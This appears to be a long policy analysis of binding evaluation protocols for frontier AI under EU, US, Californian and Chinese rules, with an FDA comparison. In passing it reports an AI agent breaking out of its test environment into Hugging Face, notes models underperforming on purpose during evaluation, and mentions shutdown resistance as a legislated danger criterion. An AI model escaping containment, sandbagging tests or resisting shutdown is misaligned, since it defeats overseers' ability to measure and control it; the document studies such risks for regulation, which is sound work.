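# Binding evaluation protocols for frontier AI: what regulators and developers must do

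## What a binding evaluation protocol is and where the law stands

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before releasing such a model, its developer usually tests whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. At first, developers chose these tests themselves and decided alone what to do about the results. Lawmakers in Europe, China and several US states have since made parts of this work compulsory, though the parts differ a good deal from place to place.

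A binding evaluation protocol is a set of test rules, fixed in advance, that both the regulator and the developer are legally required to follow. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model (EU law calls it the "provider"). The regulator is the public body that can demand an evaluation or act on its result. The evaluator runs the tests, and may be the regulator's own staff, an appointed expert or a licensed private firm. Nothing quite like this exists for AI yet, but car makers have followed rules of this kind for decades. Before a manufacturer builds a car, both it and the authority that approves the car know which barrier the car will hit and at what speed.

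Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model can break into a hospital's network without human help. A full protocol would have to settle all of the following:

- Coverage: which developers and models fall under the rules, and which later changes to a model call for a new test.
- Tests: the tasks themselves, for instance a simulated hospital network that the model must try to take over.
- Access: what the evaluator gets and for how long. The public version of the model may refuse the task outright, so the evaluator may need a version without that protection.
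- Scoring: what counts as success, how many attempts the model gets, and with which tools.
- Decision rule: what follows from the score. The rule might be that a model which takes over the network in more than one attempt in ten needs extra protections before release. That one-in-ten mark is a threshold, the level at which a legal consequence follows.
- Deadline: how long each side has. Without one, a regulator could block a release simply by never finishing, and a developer could hand over access too late for anyone to use it.
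- Challenge and retest: how the developer can dispute a result, and when someone has to run the test again.

These parts depend on one another. A threshold of one success in ten attempts means little if the scoring rules leave open whether the model gets ten minutes or ten hours for each one.

### What makes a learned model different

Engineers build a learned model by choosing a mathematical structure and running a training procedure over a very large body of data, rather than by writing its behaviour as a list of instructions. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how an input turns into an output, until the outputs come close to what the engineers want. The developer has to try out the finished model to learn what else it can do. Four properties of such models cause most of the problems for a test protocol.

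An evaluator has no specification to check a frontier AI model against, whereas a lift inspector can compare a lift with its drawing and load rating. A developer may publish a document about how its model ought to behave, but that document does not list everything the model can do. The evaluator therefore has to search for dangerous abilities, and may find none because they looked in the wrong place.

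Outputs also vary from run to run. A language model normally picks each piece of text at random from a weighted set of options, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who makes five attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), while one who makes a hundred has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The two evaluators could easily report opposite findings about the same model.

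A model's measured ability depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out what the model can do through prompts, tools and extra training. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. For that reason, developers often give US government evaluators versions with weakened or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Such a version suits a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do, but is no use for a safeguard evaluation, which measures how well the released version's protections stop misuse.

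Finally, models change after release. Developers retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions or connect them to new tools, and customers build their own software around them. A crash test remains useful because later cars are built like the one tested. That assumption needs checking for an AI model, so the US agreements allow for assessment both before and after release.

### Three things "binding" can mean

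The word "binding" covers three separate duties, and a law can impose one of them without the others.

The lightest is a duty on the developer to test. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, works roughly this way. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk. The developer must then follow its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover, but the company decides much of the content, so a developer that promises less testing has fewer commitments to breach. China also imposes a duty to assess, but for a different purpose. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, describes 2023 rules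 that require certain public-facing AI services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state.

A stricter duty requires developers to let others test their models, and the clearest example is Article 92 of the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may demand access to a general-purpose model through an API (a software connection for sending the model requests) or by other technical means, "including source code". It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that withholds access.

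The remaining duty falls on the regulator, which must keep to the test it has announced. It could then neither switch to a harder test after seeing a good result nor quietly ease the test for a company with friends in government. But a developer can train a model to pass a test it knows in advance, and a fixed test may miss a danger nobody had thought of when the rules were issued. Perhaps partly for these reasons, this duty is the least developed of the three. Article 92 obliges the Commission to give the legal basis, purpose, reasons and time limit of each access request, but not to name its tests or pass mark beforehand. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedural detail. At the federal level in the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified benchmark but states that it creates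 no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under it to hold the government to a promised test.

### The regimes as of December 2026

Most of the American entries below rely on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers the period up to June 2026.

| Regime | What is mandatory | For whom | Source |
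|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluating the model; assessing and reducing systemic risks. Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice those trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Kodama and Chen |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Giving the Commission or its experts access on request. Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models | European Commission |
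| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing for developers; agencies must build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework | Federal agencies | Federal Register |
| US CAISI agreements | Nothing by statute; access before and after release by agreement | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all by choice | NIST; CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a safety framework; reporting incidents. Outside testing is optional | Large developers: at least 10²⁶ training operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue (incident reports: smaller ones too) | Kodama and Chen; CSIS |
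| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. In force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Kodama and Chen |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework, plus evaluation by a third party | Frontier developers | CSIS |
| China, Interim Measures of 2023 | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise the public | Carvao |
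| United Kingdom | Nothing; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Nobody | No statute |

### The European Union

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them choose how to show that they have. Most follow the Code of Practice, a detailed document that companies can choose to sign. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A developer that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, such developers should expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

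CSIS points out that the Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. The Code requires them to do so for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. European developers are therefore subject to outside testing through either a code they chose to sign or a power the Commission may choose not to use.

Article 92 gives the Commission two grounds for using that power. It may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risk, particularly after its scientific panel has raised a formal alert. Neither ground is tied to a release date, so Article 92 lets the Commission inspect models but does not require every new model to pass an evaluation before release.

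The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, first used its formal powers in late August 2026, when it sent companies requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while an article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for the first requests, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had already written to more than 30 companies.

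The requests came in two sets. One asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of that set, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal talks. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Model developers can still be fined €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring an Article 91 request or answering it falsely, according to Mondaq. The "simple" request that Mondaq says a recipient is free to ignore is one about an AI system.

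The European Commission has apparently not opened an evaluation under Article 92, as the public record up to early December 2026 contains no sign of one. This is weak evidence, because the Commission could have started one without announcing it, but it fits the Office's stated order of work. The Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice", and a compliance evaluation can only follow an information request that has fallen short.

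Some of the method, including some of the rules on access and challenge, is also still under discussion for embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on these evaluations in January 2027. Its questions included what access would be appropriate, who might grade the evaluators, and how to resolve disputes over the scope of an assessment.

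### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules are mandatory and address a different concern from the one in Brussels and Washington, though they look stricter than Europe's because they apply before a service reaches the public. They cover services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", and the Cyberspace Administration of China keeps the registries. Carvao stresses how closely the system is tied to information control and content restrictions. A service could pass an assessment built for that purpose without anyone having measured whether the underlying model can attack a power grid.

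Britain, by contrast, has no statute that obliges a developer to hand over a model for testing. The government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models with the developers' consent.

### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two weeks after rejecting a stronger draft. That draft provided for a 90-day review before release, which The Next Web describes as mandatory. Under the signed order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it early.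 The 30 days precede that early release, not necessarily the public launch. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how the scheme works in practice. On 3 August the White House said that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the text five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

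Critics have faulted both the voluntary participation and the secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that gaps will open if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as intermediary assessors. That would help with mistakes, but developers would still have no way to hold the government to the benchmark, which would stay classified.

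The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs a separate, older testing program. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI that have since been renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its testing is broader than the order's cyber benchmark because it also covers biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Very little law supports this government testing. CAISI had no permanent statutory basis in May, and developers participate by agreement. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September, which includes commitments on internal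 controls and audits, is also voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains.

The US government has still restricted access to frontier models, though through export controls rather than a testing scheme. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued a directive that barred people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

Binding duties on American developers come from the states, where the dispute has been over whether to require outside testing. California added a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, under which developers need only disclose whether they used one. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar requirement and lost it after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, and CSIS calls it a "hard obligation". A Michigan bill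 with a similar clause is not close to passing. The CSIS comparison leaves unclear whether Illinois requires testing, because it uses third-party "evaluation" and "auditing" almost interchangeably. The two can be very different, since an auditor may only check that a company followed its own procedures, without testing the model.

The law could change soon. Section 3(c) limits how the executive order may be read, but it does not stop Congress from making tests compulsory by statute, an option the Congressional Research Service presented to lawmakers in July. The Congress that sits from January 2027 will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At least one frontier AI bill is already being redrafted for the new Congress. President Trump can still veto legislation,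 and his administration wants any federal law to override the states' rules.

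## Which models and which changes must be tested

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill, one of those that members of Congress are redrafting, has not passed and will have to be reintroduced when the new Congress sits in January. It is still worth studying because it defines in detail which models would come under federal oversight and which later changes to a model would matter. A binding protocol has to settle both before anyone runs a test. Lawmakers can select models by the computing power used to train them, the size of the developer, or what the models turn out to be able to do.

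### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so it can tell whether a model meets the threshold without testing it. The bill would cover a company as soon as it begins a large enough training run, as California's SB 53 already does.

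Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may stay under the threshold. The bill appears to allow for this, since it requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to consider "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when reviewing the thresholds every two years. But the Under Secretary may only raise them. That helps if the thresholds start to cover ordinary models, but not if a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations becomes able to attack a power grid. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the thresholds as calibrated to reach developers who present catastrophic risk, but thresholds that can only go up will not always reach those developers.

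Later training also counts toward the total, so a model can cross the line after its release. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it well over the EU line but under the American one. The developer then uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to improve the model's performance on long programming tasks. This brings the total to 9.5 × 10²⁵, still under the American line. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a narrower set of data) with another 1 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶. The model is now a frontier model under the bill, although fine-tuning accounted for less than a tenth of the compute and may have changed the model's abilities very little. Developers would therefore have to keep a running total of compute for every model they continue to train.

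The bill is less clear about fine-tuning by a company other than the original developer. If a start-up downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and adds a small amount of its own training, it could become a frontier developer, because the bill's count of operations "includes computing for the original training run". But the bill defines a frontier developer as a company that "has trained" such a model, and the start-up did only a small part of the training.

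### The developer's size

The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. A company enters a higher tier only if its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months both exceed the thresholds for that tier.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents |
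| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | The above, plus a published safety framework and a yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Obernolte said that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Large companies can also better afford the work. The figures include affiliates, so a company could not avoid oversight by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

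The weak point is that a developer must pass both thresholds. A laboratory with rich investors could spend $20 billion on a very capable model, sell nothing, and remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework. Anthropic has proposed rules that would close this gap by covering developers of very large models with either over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

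Obernolte and Trahan have moved some way in this direction. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that their June draft set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold would have left out many more companies with small sales.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, depends even more heavily on sales. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but only of systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). On that wording, the bill would not cover a new system until it had earned $500 million in a year, however dangerous it was.

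### Measured capability

Lawmakers could avoid these gaps by naming the dangerous abilities directly, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a human tries to shut the model down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

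Capability comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is awkward as a rule for coverage, because a model must be tested to learn whether the testing rules apply to it. A developer that tests half-heartedly will find fewer dangerous abilities and so face fewer duties. Capability therefore works better as a second step. Models above a compute threshold can get a short first test, and the results can determine which of them need a full evaluation. The FRONTIER Act contains something like this second step, since large developers must set risk thresholds and check each frontier model against them. But they choose the thresholds themselves, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would write.

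### What exactly goes into the test

"The model" can mean the bare weights, the weights with protections such as refusals and filters, or a finished product with tools such as a web browser. Testing each of these can give very different results, since a product's protections may block answers that its weights could produce.

The way a developer releases a model should decide which version the evaluator tests. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can train the refusals away, so the evaluator should test the model without protections and also try some fine-tuning. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, the evaluator needs a version without protections for the capability evaluation and the product customers will get, with its tools, for the safeguard evaluation. Kodama and Chen note that the access described in the EU's Code of Practice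 may include "minimally guardrailed" versions where they exist.

The legal texts are looser than this. The EU Act regulates the general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" and treats products built on it as separate systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed organisation assesses a very large developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and protections, so it examines the company at least as much as any particular model.

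### When a change calls for a new evaluation

The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, and adding a feature. The definition is circular, because a developer must assess a change if it needs assessing. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria.

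After such a change, the developer must publish a new report no later than the modified model's release. The report must include any risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework, and their results. Frontier developers in the lowest tier are not required to keep a framework, so their reports might contain no risk assessments.

Article 55 of the EU Act, by contrast, requires evaluation but does not list the changes that call for a new one. The Code's rule on outside evaluators applies to new frontier models but does not define when an altered model counts as new. The table applies the EU and American rules to a model that a large developer has already released through its own servers, though the EU answers are less certain.

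| Change | New evaluation under the FRONTIER Act? | New evaluation under EU rules? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Yes; the bill names this example | Probably by the developer, since its filters no longer protect anyone. Outside evaluators only if this counts as a new model |
| Customers can fine-tune the model on their own data | Yes, if the change is significant; the bill names this example too | Probably by the developer, since customers might train the refusals away. Outside evaluators as above |
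| The model gets a web browser and a command line | Very likely, as a new feature that lets it act on other computers | Unclear, because the product has changed and the weights have not |
| The developer gives the model more reinforcement learning and leaves the product otherwise the same | Unclear, unless the result counts as a new model | Yes if it counts as a new model; outside evaluators too, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one |

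The last row is the strangest, because further training is the change most likely to give a model new abilities. The bill's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes in how a model is deployed, yet its definition of a frontier model refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that further training counts too. The Under Secretary's criteria could resolve this, and should probably include any training that measurably improves a dangerous ability. They would also need to exclude trivial features, such as a button that reads answers aloud, which hardly call for another test of whether the model can help build a weapon.

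Vague wording would have more serious consequences for developers under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying it with substantial modifications. A developer that misjudged a change would have released a model without a compulsory government review, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have failed to publish a report.

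In Europe, the Commission can request access to a model without waiting for a particular change. In its guidelines, it anticipates making such requests to developers outside the Code "throughout the entire model lifecycle".

### Models that only the developer uses

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, for example to write software or help train the next model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Internal use alone therefore does not trigger a public report.

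Some of the bill's other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and must send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California already requires similar summaries. For very large developers, the outside organisation must also assess internal use, but it only has to report every six months. Employees could therefore use a new model for much of that time before it appeared in any outside report.

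Trahan's redraft may go further. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, it would require developers to report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, and to let auditors check it. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, covers only systems that operators offer to third parties, which leaves out internal models. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast points out, that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act might have covered it, because it counts "loss of control" of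 a model as a reportable incident. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, though its author is not a lawyer.

### Does the EU Act reach a model still under test?

The same breach started an argument in Europe about whether the AI Act applies to such incidents. Experts think it does not, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German article that draws on reporting by Euronews. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this reading, Articles 55 and 92 do not cover unreleased models.

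A Commission official disagreed, according to Hardwareluxx, and said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. One argument for this view is that the exemption does not cover testing under real-world conditions. A model that is attacking another company's servers is acting in the real world, although its developer never planned a real-world test. A more practical argument is that the exemption presumably exists because a model in a laboratory cannot hurt the public, and in this case it could.

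The experts seem to have the stronger argument on the wording, at least for a model that the developer has never released. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents, but that does not show that the Act applies, and the Commission has not announced any finding of a breach. Even if the official is right, the Act would start to apply only once something had gone wrong. That might justify an investigation or a fine afterwards, but it could not justify a duty to evaluate the model beforehand, because nobody knows before a test whether the model will escape from it.

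The exemption also matters less than it first appears. A model already on the market does not become exempt when its developer runs another test on it. Once a new model is released, the AI Office can ask about its earlier internal testing in the "structured dialogue" that the European Commission may hold before requesting access under Article 92. The exemption leaves a gap mainly for models that stay inside the company.

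### Should testing come before internal use?

The case for testing earlier is that a model can cause harm before it has any customers. An internal model may also have fewer filters than a released one, and access to the company's own code and computers. If it helps train its successor, a hidden fault could carry over into a model the company later releases.

The main drawback of testing internal versions is delay. The Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days of access before release. If a regulator required the same for every internal version, a developer that produced a new version each week would have about four waiting at any time, and the first would be out of date when the evaluators finished. Outsiders would also need to see some of the company's most secret work. Testing is itself a kind of internal use, so an early test does not remove the danger unless the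 developer can contain the model. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act for this reason, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

A more workable rule would base the testing requirement on what the developer lets the model do. Engineers could try out new versions freely in a sealed environment, but a version would have to be evaluated before it got internet access, permission to change the company's code, or a role in training other models. Most experimental versions would never reach that point. The regulator would still need a way to learn when a developer grants these permissions, because outsiders can't see this happen.

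## Writing the test protocol and changing it

Once a law specifies which models need testing, someone has to write the test. The EU states a general duty and relies on a code of practice to fill in the detail. China publishes pass marks and minimum numbers of test questions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which faces a similar problem with clinical trials, can agree a separate protocol with the maker of each drug. The choice of approach affects how much a developer knows in advance, how much say it has over its own test, and how easily anyone can change the test later.

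### The EU's general duty and its code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not contain any such protocols. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately try to make the model misbehave. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act makes evaluation a legal duty without defining it technically, which leaves developers to define it themselves. They also see why lawmakers left out the detail, since methods change so quickly that a detailed rule could soon be obsolete.

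The Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). The Code's evaluation rules are mainly in an appendix to the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Subject | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
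|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | Results that are accurate in the test setting, hold in real use, and that others can reproduce | Sample sizes and margins of error |
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art effort that at least matches what likely misusers could manage and the tools customers will have | How much money or staff time this takes |
| Deception | Techniques that reduce the risk of a model underperforming on purpose | Which techniques |
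| Open-ended testing | Some exploration beyond set tasks, to find unexpected behaviour | How much |
| Safeguards | Tests under attack, in more depth where the developer relies more on the safeguard | What failure rate is acceptable |
| Evaluation team | Skill in testing and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years of relevant work | Whether a particular team qualifies |
| Time and resources | Enough computing power, engineers and time; at least 20 business days suits most evaluations | When a shorter period would do |
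| Outside evaluators | Independent testing, unless the model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified | How hard the developer must search |

The right-hand column includes most of what a developer would need to predict whether it will pass. The Code also leaves the thresholds to the developer, which must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" in its own safety framework. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do.

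METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has drafted an example of such a framework, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). One of its tiers begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR points out that the Code does not prescribe this figure. A developer could choose sixteen hours instead and, if it justified the choice, might still comply. A developer using eight hours and one using sixteen could then draw different conclusions from the same test result.

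The Code's standard also changes without anyone amending it, because the Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". When a university group publishes a better way to draw out a model's hacking ability, developers may have to adopt it. This keeps the rules current, but a developer cannot tell from the text whether last year's method is still good enough.

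The Code also lets a developer change its framework after testing begins. A developer that sees an awkward result could redefine the tier, as long as it records the reason in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Office might well object, but the Code does not require the developer to wait for its consent.

### China's fixed numbers

China has gone furthest in putting figures on paper. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document to support the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it sets a clear standard for the security assessment that the Measures require. The main figures in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) are these:

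| Part of the assessment | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 2,000 questions on 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

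The developer must check the answers by hand, by keyword and with a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), and each check must reach 90%. One of the two refusal tests requires the model to refuse and the other requires it to answer, so a model cannot pass both by refusing everything.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. It keeps the 90% pass mark and the sizes of the question banks, though it puts the banks in an appendix marked "for Reference". The "T" in its number means it is a recommended standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The centre doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release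 new models so fast.

The 2024 document is more flexible than its figures suggest. A developer can run the assessment itself if three responsible people sign the report (one person can sign in two roles). If it uses a different measure with the same safety effect, it can explain this and offer proof, but the report must then describe the requirements as only "partially met". The 2,000-question minimum is a "should" requirement, and failing one of these does not count against the overall result.

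A bigger weakness is that the developer builds the question bank. The document prescribes how many questions to include on each risk, but a company can reach 90% more easily by writing easy ones, so pass marks are comparable across companies only if the questions are similarly difficult.

A model that falls short of the 90% standard can also pass by chance. Suppose a model would answer 89% of all relevant questions safely. On a random sample of 1,000 questions, it would still have about a 17% chance of scoring 90% or better. A larger sample would reduce that chance, as would requiring the model to beat the pass mark by a margin.

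China's method works best for risks that evaluators can count, such as answers with banned or discriminatory content. A 90% pass rate would be far too low for some other dangers, since a model could pass while giving working instructions for a biological weapon in one answer out of ten. The 2024 document tells developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help create such weapons, but it sets no test or numerical threshold for these risks.

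### An agreement for each product

A drug company that wants to know whether its planned trial will satisfy the FDA can request a Special Protocol Assessment. Congress wrote the procedure into the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1997. For a late-stage trial, it works as follows:

1. The company sends the FDA its full protocol, normally at least 90 days before the trial begins, with specific questions. It might ask whether 700 patients are enough, or whether lower blood pressure is an acceptable measure of success.
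2. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. The reply states whether the agency agrees with the design, the size of the trial and the planned analysis.
3. If they disagree, the company can revise the protocol and ask again, request a meeting, or run the trial without an agreement.
4. If they agree, the FDA puts the agreement in writing and adds it to the official record.
5. Once the trial has begun, the agreement can change in only two ways. The company can consent in writing, or the director of the FDA's reviewing division can find that a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug" has come to light since the start. The director must put that decision in writing and offer the company a meeting.

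The agreement gives the company some protection against the FDA deciding, years and many millions of dollars later, that the company should have run a different trial. It does not guarantee approval, because the results still have to show that the drug works.

An AI regulator could offer something similar. A developer would submit its planned tests for a new model, including the tools, number of attempts and thresholds, and the regulator would accept them or explain what was missing. The tests could suit the model better than a national standard would, and the developer would know in advance whether they were acceptable. The developer could not quietly change them afterwards, as it can under the EU Code.

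Timing would be harder than it is for drugs. A 45-day wait is short compared with a multi-year drug trial, but a developer may release a new model every few months. The agreement would probably have to cover a family of similar models, with a short confirmation for each one. The regulator would also have to avoid agreeing to an easier test for one company than for its rival. It could publish each method after the model is released so that others could compare them.

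### How Amarin lost its agreement

The exception for new scientific issues can undo much of the protection, as the Irish drug company Amarin discovered. In 2012 the FDA approved its drug Vascepa, a purified fish oil that lowers triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood), for people with very high levels. Amarin also wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people with moderately high levels who were already taking statins. It had an agreement with the FDA for the trial, called ANCHOR, and the trial achieved the agreed measure of success, a fall in triglycerides.

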